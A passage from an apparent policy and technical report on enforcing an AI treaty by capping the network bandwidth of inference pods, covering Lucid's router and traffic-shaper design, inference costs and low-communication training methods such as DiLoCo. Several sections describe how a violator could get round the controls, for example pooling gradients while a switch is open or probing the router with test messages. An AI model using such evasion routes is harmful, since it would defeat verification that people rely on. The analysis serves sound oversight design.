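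Smaller pods would tighten this limit but make inference less efficient. Scher and Thiergart note that a pod needs only enough chips to hold the model, which was around ten for the best models of 2024. Larger pods, perhaps up to 128 chips, serve users more cheaply. They also point out that governments could make pods too small for the largest models. A data centre with pods of four chips could then show that it was neither training such a model nor running one efficiently.

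### Larger racks and inference chips

The fastest links end at the edge of the rack or scale-up domain, so either would be a convenient definition of a pod, but manufacturers keep enlarging the domain. The table shows how many parameters each domain can hold, at one byte per parameter for serving and eight for training. These are upper limits, since a working system also needs memory for users' conversations when serving or for activations when training.

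| Scale-up domain | Accelerators | Fast memory | Largest model it could serve | Largest model it could train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.64 trillion parameters | 0.08 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.5 TB | 13.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 20.7 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,024 | 295 TB | 295 trillion | 37 trillion |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2,070 TB | 2,070 trillion | 259 trillion |

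The Vera Rubin row understates the change. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the rack also has 54 TB of slower processor memory, for a total of about 75 TB. At eight bytes per parameter, the training state of Lucid's six-trillion-parameter model takes 48 TB, which would fit in a Vera Rubin rack but exceeds all the memory in a GB200 rack. A run confined to one rack also takes less time, because the new accelerator trains 3.5 times as fast as the GB300's, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

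NVIDIA plans much larger domains. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a set of notes on the company's spring conference, lists systems called NVL144, NVL576 and NVL1152, after the number of accelerators in each. If its chips had as much memory as Vera Rubin's, the largest would have about 330 TB. A treaty that allowed "one scale-up domain per pod" would permit sixteen times as many accelerators per pod with that system as with today's racks.

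Google's TPUs already present this problem. Google also calls its scale-up domains pods, but it uses them for training as well as inference. The previous generation, Ironwood, joined up to 9,216 chips in a pod, according to Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give a peak of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at four-bit precision for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. At a third of that speed, the pod would do about six times as many useful operations per second as the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama. A cap on the pod's outside link would not stop a training run that stayed within the pod.

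The operator would have to divide a group like this before it could count as an inference pod. In the TPU 8i, the optical links seem to be a natural place to divide it. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), four chips form a board, copper cables join eight boards into a group, and optical switches join up to 36 groups. An inspector could check that nobody had connected the optical links. Each group would then have 32 chips and 9.2 TB of memory, enough to serve the six-trillion-parameter model, though the operator would lose the wider network that Google designed to make large models respond faster.

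Buying chips meant for inference, such as the 8i, does not prevent a data centre from training models. Google designed the 8i for serving models and the 8t for pretraining, but Gupta and Mugazambi write that both support the full AI lifecycle, so the 8i can still do pretraining, though less efficiently. They also recommend the 8i for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX is more specialised. NVIDIA lists 256 accelerators per rack, each with only 500 MB of very fast on-chip memory. A rack's 128 GB could hold the training state of a model with at most 16 billion parameters. But holding a six-trillion-parameter model for inference would take 47 racks, so NVIDIA sells them as companions to Vera Rubin. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* explains that the ordinary accelerators process the context while the Groq chips generate the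 answer. According to NVIDIA, the two kinds of chip compute every layer jointly, so they must constantly exchange activations. A pod would therefore need both kinds of rack and a fast link between them, and the Vera Rubin half could still be used for training.

Hardware that could only run inference would make the network less important. Scher and Thiergart list such hardware among the measures that governments would have to start developing well before they needed them. Until it exists, a treaty would do better to define a pod by its total memory and computing speed than by its number of racks or the purpose for which a company sells the chips.

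### Setting the cap

Proposed caps range from 100 KB/s to 125 MB/s in each direction. The last column of the table shows how long a pod would take to send the uncompressed 2 TB gradient of a trillion-parameter model.

| Cap | Applies to | Reasoning | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | One rack | Five times the average token traffic of Google's accelerators | 231 days |
| 125 KB/s | 128 H100s | Llama 3.1 405B reading prompts, with about 50 per cent to spare | 185 days |
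| 1 MB/s | One server with two A100s | Above the inference traffic in the two-server experiment | 23 days |
| 10 MB/s | One rack | A few MB/s of compressed text, with room to spare | 2.3 days |
| 125 MB/s | 72 GB200s | Prompts containing many images, with twice the estimated peak | 4.4 hours |

The lowest figure comes from Google's total traffic. In 2025 Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of roughly three million H100s, which averages about 20 KB/s for a rack as powerful as 100 H100s. But that average includes chips that were training models or idle. A GB200 rack that only reads prompts needs 4 MB/s, 200 times as much, so a cap based on the average would force the operator to leave most of that rack unused.

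Lucid estimates that a rack running its six-trillion-parameter model, which uses 400 billion parameters per token, can read 450,000 tokens per second at full speed. At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 MB/s. Encryption and message formatting could triple this to between 5 and 6 MB/s. Images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a rack reading mostly images might need 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid roughly doubles the upper figure to get its proposed limit of 125 MB/s, averaged over each minute.

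Lucid's cap is exactly a thousand times the one that Scher and Thiergart suggest, partly because Lucid's rack handles 11 times as many tokens per second as the pod of H100s. Counting text in bytes instead of 17-bit token numbers almost doubles the traffic. Encryption and formatting triple it, images multiply it by another 11, and the remaining factor of 1.4 is extra headroom.

Only the factor of 11 in tokens per second reflects a faster pod. The operator could avoid much of the rest of the difference by converting text to token numbers outside the pod and sending images elsewhere. Lucid's rack would then need about 1 MB/s, before allowing for encryption and formatting. Whether to set the cap at a few megabytes per second or at 125 MB/s therefore depends mostly on whether the pod handles images. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods text-only and putting the others under additional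 oversight.

Lucid's estimate of reading speed is probably too high for such a large model. It implies about 2.6 times as much useful arithmetic per second as LMSYS achieved when reading prompts on the same kind of rack. But the cap might be too low for a smaller model. A model that accepted images and ran as fast as DeepSeek's did on LMSYS's rack could need between 94 and 280 MB/s. Either the cap has to depend on the model as well as the hardware, or the operator has to accept that small models will sometimes run below full speed.

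Separate caps on incoming and outgoing data would help. Scher and Thiergart recommend setting them to suit the pod's intended use, since a pod that writes long answers sends data out slowly. Lucid estimates that a rack sends out 1 to 2 MB/s of text, or about 10 MB/s for services that return long lists of numbers instead, but its design allows 125 MB/s in each direction. Data-parallel training needs both directions, so the slower one limits its speed. An outgoing cap of 10 MB/s would raise the time to send a 2 TB gradient from 4.4 hours to 2.3 days without affecting the images that users send in. The incoming cap still matters, because an operator could train a model elsewhere and load it into the pod.

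### Loading approved models

The operator also has to load a model into the pod. At 125 KB/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, as long as sending one of its gradients. The six-trillion-parameter model, at 6 TB, would take a year and a half. At Lucid's 125 MB/s, the larger model would still take more than 13 hours, compared with about seven seconds over the full frontend of a GB300 rack.

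Taking thirteen hours to load a model might be acceptable if operators did it only when a new model came out every few months, but they load models much more often. They also restart machines after failures and start extra copies when demand rises, which is why Vahdat and Lohmeyer advertise a service that loads models five times faster. A data centre that needed half a day to replace a failed copy would have to keep many spares running.

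The switch that Scher and Thiergart propose for each pod would avoid this by opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but a violator could exploit it. At 0.9 TB/s, a pod could send out a 2 TB gradient in a little over two seconds, so several pods could train separately for two days and exchange their results while the switch was open. Two days is about 28,000 steps at Llama's pace. The low-communication run in the two-server experiment went only 500 steps between exchanges, so training may not work well with exchanges this rare, but there is still no need to allow them.

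A safer fast path would carry data only into the pod, and only from a store of approved models. The parties could record each model's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and a device on the path could refuse any file whose hash was not on record. The pod would still send its answers through the slow link. This only works if somebody reviews new models before they enter the store. Otherwise, an operator could train in several pods, combine the results, submit them as a routine update and distribute them through the fast path.

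Local storage would reduce the need for a fast path, because the operator could keep several approved models on drives inside the rack and switch between them without using the network. Lucid allows each pod 4 TB of fast storage, which is too little even for its reference model at one byte per parameter. The standard GB300 configuration in NVIDIA's parts list has eight 4 TB drives per tray, or 576 TB per rack.

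That is enough to store the training state of Lucid's hypothetical 60-trillion-parameter model, which needs 480 TB. Training from drives would be inefficient because they are much slower than memory, but their capacity weakens the argument that a pod is too small to hold the model. Lucid recognises this risk and recommends that operators declare their storage and inspectors check it. Operators would have to remove or disable nearly all the drives in a GB300 rack, and would then depend even more on a supervised fast path.

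### Lucid's design

Lucid combines these choices into a complete layout. Each pod is one rack with limited memory and storage. A device called a traffic shaper enforces the cap on each pod's connection to the rest of the data centre, and pods have no direct links to one another. Lucid also adds a special router for users' requests and a rule that models' tools must run outside the pod.

The router assigns each request at random to one of at least 100 pods. A pod can receive data only through the router, so nobody outside can choose which pod gets a message. This is meant to stop an operator from linking pods into a pipeline. Suppose a violator splits a model into 36 stages and spreads them evenly over the pods. Only one pod in 36 holds the stage that needs a given set of activations. On average, the violator would have to send them 36 times to reach a suitable pod, and every failed attempt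 would use up another pod's incoming bandwidth.

Lucid points out that an operator who decides which pods share a router can get round this by putting 100 pods with the same stage behind one router, so that any of them will do as a destination. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After each reshuffle, a violator would have to move its training state to the right pods again. Replacing the contents of a single rack's memory at 125 MB/s would take 30 to 70 hours.

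Random routing provides much less protection when every pod can hold the whole model. In data-parallel training, all pods need the same average gradient, so a message is useful wherever it arrives. By Lucid's formula, the router adds no penalty once the entire training state fits in one pod, which leaves only the cap. Lucid therefore presents the design as a barrier to training models larger than those the pods can serve, and leaves smaller runs to a later system based on recomputation.

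The rule about tools closes another channel. Many AI services let a model search the web, call other programs or run code while it works on an answer. In Lucid's design, the pod would only send out a short, structured request. Software outside the pod would carry it out and submit the result as a new request, which the router would again send to a random pod. No internet connection would start inside the pod. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers, since they would also have to move debugging, direct database access and any software that keeps a user's session on one machine out of the pod. Random routing would also add computation, because the next pod would have to process the whole conversation again.

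All of this works only if there are no hidden connections. Lucid proposes cameras, purpose-built enclosures, surprise inspections and an initial check inside every machine for undeclared wireless equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest surrounding each pod with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They note that a connection as fast as a 5G phone's, about 62.5 MB/s, could be enough for a distributed training run. That is 500 times their proposed cap. The two sides would also have to trust the shapers and routers, and Lucid suggests installing two shapers in series, one from each side.

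The components are mostly ordinary networking equipment, so Lucid's claim that governments could deploy them quickly is believable. The claim that they would slow the training of a 60-trillion-parameter model at least 350-fold has much less support. Lucid discloses that the AI system Claude generated the analysis behind that figure. The company is also developing the product it evaluates, and it has not yet built the design or let anyone try to defeat it. It plans to build a working version and have testers attack it on a partner's cluster.

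## What inference would still work and what it would cost

The limits would affect text services least, because a chat message takes up only a few hundred bytes. Coding agents are a harder test because they work with much longer texts. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each developer request, the agent made an average of 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 uses of a tool, such as reading a file or running a test. A typical call involved 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports similar proportions for Claude Code, with a median of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

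At four bytes per token, the new text in a typical call is only 3.5 KB. But the usual programming interfaces keep no record of the conversation, so the agent resends the whole history every time, as *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each call therefore sends about 480 KB, which would take almost four seconds under a cap of 125 KB/s.

In total, the agents that Zhu and colleagues studied sent 23 times as much text as the model had to process afresh. Lucid's example rack can process about 450,000 tokens per second. If it served only agents like these, it would receive up to 42 MB/s of text, most of it repeated. Lucid's figure is 1.8 MB/s because it assumes that the rack processes every incoming token from scratch. The operator can avoid the repetition by keeping the transcripts on an ordinary server outside the pod and sending only the new text into the pod. Traffic from coding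 agents would then fit under a cap of a few megabytes per second.

Lucid Computing's rule that tools must run outside the pod would change little for these agents, because Claude Code and Codex usually run their commands on the developer's computer and the provider only answers calls to the model. The rule would matter more for services in which the provider runs the tools beside the model, but even there it would add only a few milliseconds per call. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls lasting more than a minute take up 85 per cent of all tool time, so this delay would be hard to notice. Lucid also expects little friction for classification, for ranking search results and for turning documents into lists of numbers that a search system can compare.

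### The KV cache

A model can avoid reprocessing the 119,000 earlier tokens if the pod has kept the conversation's "KV cache". When a model processes a token, its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take in their content. The keys and values stay the same as long as the preceding text does, so the pod can store them in the cache and reuse them at the next call.

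The cache is far larger than the text. Each of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. That is 327,680 bytes per token, about 160,000 times the two bytes that identify the token. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) use this figure as a stand-in for the confidential models behind Microsoft's office assistants. They estimate that a session with Microsoft's Deep Research agent at the 99th percentile for length needs more memory than an H100 has.

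Newer models have much smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports a 2.4 GB cache for a prompt of 128,000 tokens on an internal model with a trillion parameters. Only a quarter of that model's layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Sending 2.4 GB to another pod at Lucid's 125 MB/s, the loosest cap anyone has proposed, would still take 19 seconds. A server with eight H200 accelerators can read the whole prompt again in 7.4 seconds, so recomputing the cache would be faster than fetching it.

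Companies today share caches between servers by keeping them in pools of ordinary memory that any server can reach over a fast network. *SAC* (2026) describes a general shift towards such pools, but finds them too slow for models with sparse attention, which pick out small pieces of the cache at every layer.

To measure what the pools contribute, Wang and colleagues recorded two hours of coding-agent traffic on Alibaba's model platform and replayed part of it on 32 accelerators, each with its own copy of a small model. With unlimited storage, the machines could have reused 82 per cent of the prompt tokens. Alibaba's scheduler reused about 76 per cent with a shared pool and 74 per cent without one. The difference was small because the scheduler tends to send each call to the machine that already holds the conversation. A different scheduler, which put more weight on spreading the load evenly,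 reused 45 per cent without the pool and produced 36 per cent fewer tokens within the required response time.

Keeping caches inside pods therefore seems to lose little reuse if each conversation stays in one pod. Microsoft's records support this. Arya and colleagues found that a Deep Research call reused 89 per cent of its context when it reached the same group of machines as the previous call, and 29 per cent when it reached another group in the same region. The average session visited 4.5 groups, so Microsoft's routing already loses some reuse.

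A pod must also store the caches of users who pause between messages. Keeping every open Deep Research session ready would take an estimated 502 TB across Microsoft's service, or 141 TB if the service dropped sessions after an idle hour. Operators often move idle caches to drives, but Lucid would limit drives to 4 TB per pod. A GB200 rack would still have about 17 TB of processor memory to hold idle caches.

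### Reading prompts and generating answers on separate machines

Reading a prompt keeps an accelerator's arithmetic units busy. The speed of generating an answer depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch parameters and cached values from memory. When the same machines do both, a long new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Large services therefore read prompts on one group of machines and send the KV cache over the network to another group, which generates the answers.

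Moonshot AI built its chatbot Kimi this way, and *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the design let Kimi handle 75 per cent more requests under real workloads. NVIDIA's Dynamo software manages the same division of work. *What NVIDIA GTC 2026 Said About the Future of AI Connectivity*, by Astera Labs, cites a 15-fold gain with DeepSeek-R1 on GB200 racks, but Astera Labs sells networking chips and gives no baseline.

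*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast a server with eight H200s produces KV cache while reading 32,000-token prompts. The last column scales that rate up to a pod of 72 H200s that only reads prompts.

| Model | One server | 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.5 GB/s | 67 GB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.2 GB/s | 38 GB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 GB/s | 9.3 GB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.58 GB/s | 5.2 GB/s |
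| Ring-2.5-1T | 0.32 GB/s | 2.9 GB/s |

The first two models use full attention in every layer, while the others use it in fewer than half of their layers. Ring-2.5-1T comes closest to Lucid's cap but would still exceed it by a factor of 23, so both stages would have to happen in the same pod.

A single modern rack can both read prompts and generate text, with some accelerators assigned to each task and the KV cache moving between them over NVLink. DeepSeek's production groups of 32 and 144 chips total more than one rack holds, but those chips are H800s with 80 GB each. One group of each kind has 14 TB of memory in total, less than a single GB300 rack.

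The operator could not split a request between different chips in different clusters. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares 96 H20s, a weaker chip, with a mixed system in which 32 H200s read the long prompts and send the caches to 64 H20s in another cluster. The mixed system handles 54 per cent more requests, but about 15 per cent more at equal cost, because H200s are more expensive. These results come from a mathematical model of the service, based on measured chip speeds. A pod with both kinds of chip could recover some of the gain.

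Premium services that offer very fast answers may need even less hardware per model. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, software that generated 340 tokens per second for one user on a single server with eight B200s, 1.9 times the best result from a GB300 rack. Xiaomi and the Chinese company Z.ai already use TileRT commercially. It handles only one request at a time, and other machines process the prompts. Under a cap, those machines would have to be in the same pod as the TileRT server.

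### Spreading experts over many servers

Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from large groups of chips, because it takes many simultaneous conversations to keep all the experts busy. Spreading the experts across more chips also leaves more memory on each chip for KV caches. However, the chips must then exchange data constantly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports speeds above 40 GB/s for this traffic, more than 320 times Lucid's cap.

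In the SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), groups of nine servers, with 72 accelerators, generated 5.2 times as many tokens per server as groups of two. The team attributes this largely to batches four times larger, which were possible because of memory freed by using more servers. Groups of four servers read prompts up to 3.3 times as fast as groups of two, though better software explains much of that difference.

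These results make pod size crucial for older hardware. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so it does not fit on one H100 server. An operator who removed every backend cable from a hall of H100 servers could not run it at a useful speed. The operator would need to keep a small backend network that joined about nine servers into a pod. A GB200 or GB300 rack already has 72 accelerators on its fastest links, so it keeps the benefit of a large pod without a backend network.

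Groups larger than a rack bring a smaller gain. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated DeepSeek-R1 on 144 accelerators, divided into groups of different sizes:

| Accelerators per group | Tokens generated per second, per accelerator | Prompt tokens read per second, per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 62.5 | 7,097 |
| 72 | 75.9 | 5,081 |
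| 144 | 86.9 | 3,911 |

Going from 144 to 72 cuts generation speed by 13 per cent but makes prompt reading 30 per cent faster. These percentages are uncertain because the simulation gave each accelerator only about 14 conversations, and DeepSeek's real service generates about twenty times as many tokens per chip.

Engineers also have their own reasons to avoid traffic between servers. *RoofLang* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked for better ways to arrange DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 16 accelerators. For a prompt of a million tokens, keeping each token's experts within one server raised throughput by 50 per cent but required storing extra copies of the experts.

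An operator with rack-sized pods that lost both the 13 per cent gain from larger groups and the 15 per cent gain from specialised chips would need about 30 per cent more accelerators to do the same work. The true figure is probably lower, because few operators get the full benefit of both.

### The cost of random routing

All of this assumes that a conversation can return to the pod that holds its cache. With Lucid's random router and 100 pods, the next call reaches that pod only about once in a hundred times. Lucid allows for the resent text in setting its cap, but it does not estimate the extra computing and says the effect on performance needs more research.

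The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate. Without caches, the model would process 54.9 billion prompt tokens instead of 2.3 billion. Cached tokens make up 59.5 per cent of the bill, even though developers pay only about a tenth of the normal price for them. If developers paid the normal price for these tokens, the total bill would rise more than sixfold.

The increase looks even larger when estimated from chip speeds. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that each of DeepSeek's H800s reads about 4,000 uncached tokens per second and generates roughly 1,850. At those speeds, the same sessions would need 20 times as many accelerators without caches as with them. Neither estimate is exact, because the prices include a profit margin and the speeds are for shorter prompts. Each pod could also cache the standard instructions that many conversations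 share, which account for 18 to 20 per cent of reuse in Alibaba's traffic. Even so, agents would clearly become several times more expensive to run.

The network limits would affect ordinary chat much less. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat reuses only 27 per cent of its context, so without any reuse it would process 37 per cent more prompt tokens.

As a compromise, the router could choose a pod at random for a conversation's first message and send later messages to the same pod, but this would remove most of the router's protection. Wang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of reuse happens within 100 seconds, so the assignment could expire after a few minutes. Even so, a violator could open conversations with short test messages until one reached a pod with the right part of the model, then send that pod training data until the assignment expired.

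For pods that handle only text, a tighter cap looks like a better trade-off than random routing. Lucid calculates that random routing slows a forbidden pipeline by a further factor of 16 to 36. Lowering the cap from 125 MB/s to 10 MB/s would slow it 12.5-fold, and most text services could stay under 10 MB/s as long as their operators did not resend old text.

### Images, video, screenshots and robots

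Pods that handle images or video need higher caps, usually in only one direction. The table gives rough peak rates for a pod of about 72 accelerators. The text and image-reading figures are Lucid's, and the image and video generation figures use NVIDIA's reported speeds. The last three rows are illustrative calculations that assume 4 KB/s of compressed speech each way per call, a 150 KB screenshot every five seconds per agent, and three cameras per robot at 0.5 MB/s each.

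| Work | Incoming | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5–6 MB/s | 1–2 MB/s |
| Reading images | 30–60 MB/s | 1–2 MB/s |
| Generating images | Very little | 30–200 MB/s |
| Generating video | Very little | 1–65 MB/s |
| 1,000 voice calls | 4 MB/s | 4 MB/s |
| 1,000 agents using computers | 30 MB/s | Under 1 MB/s |
| 100 robots | 150 MB/s | About 1 MB/s |

The ranges for generated images and video depend on compression. A five-second clip like those in the two-server experiment is 97 MB uncompressed but about 1 MB in an ordinary video format. A rack produces about two clips every three seconds, so even uncompressed video at that resolution would fit under Lucid's cap.

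For agents that use a computer by looking at its screen, earlier screenshots matter as much as the current one. If each request included the last 20 screenshots, 1,000 agents would send 600 MB/s instead of 30 MB/s. Either the pod would have to store the earlier screenshots, or the agents would have to work much more slowly. Robots could send fewer frames, or run a small model on board and use the large one only occasionally.

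As with text, a low cap in one direction would restrict training even if the cap in the other had to be high. A robot pod with the rates in the table could receive a new two-terabyte model in under four hours, but would need 23 days to send out a gradient of that size. An image-generating pod could send the gradient in about three hours, but with an incoming cap of 1 MB/s it would need 23 days to receive the averaged result.

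Separate caps would work for every use in the table, but not for a video-editing service, which has to move large files both ways. Pods for such services would need closer supervision, and keeping their number small would limit what a violator could gain from them.

### How often operators could update their models

Lucid's six-trillion-parameter example model would take 13 hours to transfer at 125 MB/s. Without a separate fast path, it would take a week at 10 MB/s and 69 days at 1 MB/s. The pod could keep working during the transfer, because a GB200 rack could store the incoming model in its processor memory while the old one kept serving requests, then switch over in minutes. Monthly updates would be practical at 10 MB/s if the pod had enough spare bandwidth, but not at 1 MB/s.

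Operators could send small corrections faster as "adapters", sets of extra parameters that modify a model without replacing it. An adapter one per cent of the model's size would be 60 GB, which would take eight minutes to send at 125 MB/s and 100 minutes at 10 MB/s. This would help an operator who needed to fix a security flaw, or whose customers had their own adapted versions. Reinforcement learning changes the model far more often, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* notes that sending each new version to the inference machines could be slow under such limits.

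### Work that would have to move

How much other work the limits would displace depends on how companies divide their chips among serving, experiments and final training runs, which they rarely publish. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe experiments as a significant share of chip use but give no figure.

Token counts give some idea of the scale of serving. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026), a presentation for the chip company Lightmatter, compares Google's traffic with recent training runs. Google processed about 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or more than 100 trillion a day, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens over about 85 days.

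If Google had served all its tokens with a model of V4 Pro's size, one day of serving would have taken about as much arithmetic as V4 Pro's entire pretraining, even though training needs about three times as much per token. However, Google serves many of those tokens with smaller models, and the comparison leaves out experiments. It shows that serving is a very large use of accelerators, but not what fraction of them a company could convert to capped pods without hurting its research.

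Many experiments would fit in one pod. At Lucid's estimate of a GB200 rack's training speed, one rack could train an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about a month, or two months at half that speed. The limits would mainly displace experiments that test whether a method still works at larger scale, since these need many racks at once. Lucid's stricter design would displace small experiments too, because its pods would accept only approved requests to a finished model, while researchers constantly change their code, install new software and inspect running programs.

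A network limit alone would still allow some fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's training state fits in a GB200 rack, where fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take between two and five hours. Full fine-tuning of a six-trillion-parameter model needs more memory than the rack has, so it would have to move to a supervised training site. Training only an adapter for that model needs far less memory and might still fit.

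Scientific computing would divide in a similar way. Running a trained model that predicts the weather or a protein's shape is ordinary inference and could be done in a pod. A conventional weather simulation splits the atmosphere into blocks across different machines, which exchange data along the blocks' edges at every time step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such workloads. A simulation that fitted in one rack could still run, but a larger one would need a supervised site or a supercomputer that the agreement did not cover.

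## Pretraining methods that need little communication

Most of the estimates so far assume that pods exchange gradients after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that these exchanges would take about 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3 over a typical home connection, which uploads about 7.5 MB/s. With the methods that volunteers used to train Covenant-72B, a model published in March 2026, they would take about 15 months. A cap that stops ordinary training may therefore be much less effective against a developer who is willing to use such methods.

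### How DiLoCo works

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces it to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure:

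1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, using an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result has one number per parameter, like a gradient, but it covers many steps of training.
4. The groups average these differences.
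5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters, and every group continues from the result.

The outer optimizer could give every group the average of all the copies. In the original experiments, the models were much better when the outer optimizer also used momentum, which means that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier corrections. The ordinary optimizer's running averages stay within each group.

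If the groups exchange updates every 500 steps, they send 500 times less data than if they exchanged gradients of the same size at every step. Epoch AI reports that the 2023 experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the average of these copies differs slightly from the model that joint training would have produced.

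The loss grows with the number of groups. Using measurements published in 2025, Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If the same trend continued to 10,000 groups, the developer would need six times as much, though this extrapolates far beyond eight groups.

### Streaming, quantized and sparse updates

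Plain DiLoCo exchanges the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from early 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep training. In their 2026 experiments, Douillard and colleagues used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was exchanged at every step.

Developers can also shrink the updates through quantization, which stores each number less precisely. INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, used eight bits per value instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo uses four. In simulations, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that a very small network trained to completion needed five bits per value, while a language model with 70 million parameters tolerated one bit early in its training. These results don't show how many bits a large language model needs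 near the end of training, when the corrections are finer.

Sparsification goes further by leaving out most of the values. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each value sent takes two bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a factor of 146.

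Each group keeps the other 98 per cent of the update in a buffer and adds most of it to the next round, so that it isn't lost. A small correction that keeps pointing the same way grows in the buffer until it is large enough to send. This may be why SparseLoCo works with an average of 0.22 bits per parameter, well below the range that Reddy found without such a buffer.

Covenant's groups exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full-precision gradients at every step. The reduction is about 2,200-fold relative to the two-byte gradients that Scher and Thiergart used. Their cap of 125 KB/s allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, which is less than five times what Covenant achieved.

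### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants jointly trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant supplied at least eight B200 accelerators and held a full copy of the model. An average of 16.9 copies, and at most 20, contributed to each round.

| Run | Parameters | Copies of the model | Steps between exchanges | Size reduction | Tokens |
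|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 4-fold | 1 trillion |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 16.9 on average | 30 | 146-fold | 1.1 trillion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | Not stated | 1 trillion |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 3, each split over 16 chips | 10 | 64-fold for activations, none for updates | 1.1 billion |

The company 0G also says that its DiLoCoX system has 107 billion parameters and communicates 357 times more efficiently than ordinary all-reduce.

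Covenant's participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for connections limited to 13.75 MB/s for sending and 62.5 MB/s for receiving, but the exchange would take longer at those speeds. Sending an update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds, and each participant also had to download the other 19 updates, which would take ten minutes. The real connections were presumably faster.

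On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant scored 67.1 per cent. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that its developers trained in an ordinary cluster, scored 65.5. Covenant did worse than both on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 against 84.3 for Llama 2 and 82.9 for K2. Covenant was trained on less text than either, which makes its results more impressive, but the text may also have been better. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. Measuring how much the method lowered quality would require a second 72-billion-parameter model trained on the same data in the ordinary way.

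Google's experiments include such a comparison at a smaller scale. Douillard and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens both ways. The version trained with eight groups averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, while the version trained the ordinary way averaged 70.1 and 58.7. Models of up to nine billion parameters and small mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. These differences are within the noise, though a moderate loss of efficiency like the one Epoch AI describes could also be too small to see in benchmark averages.

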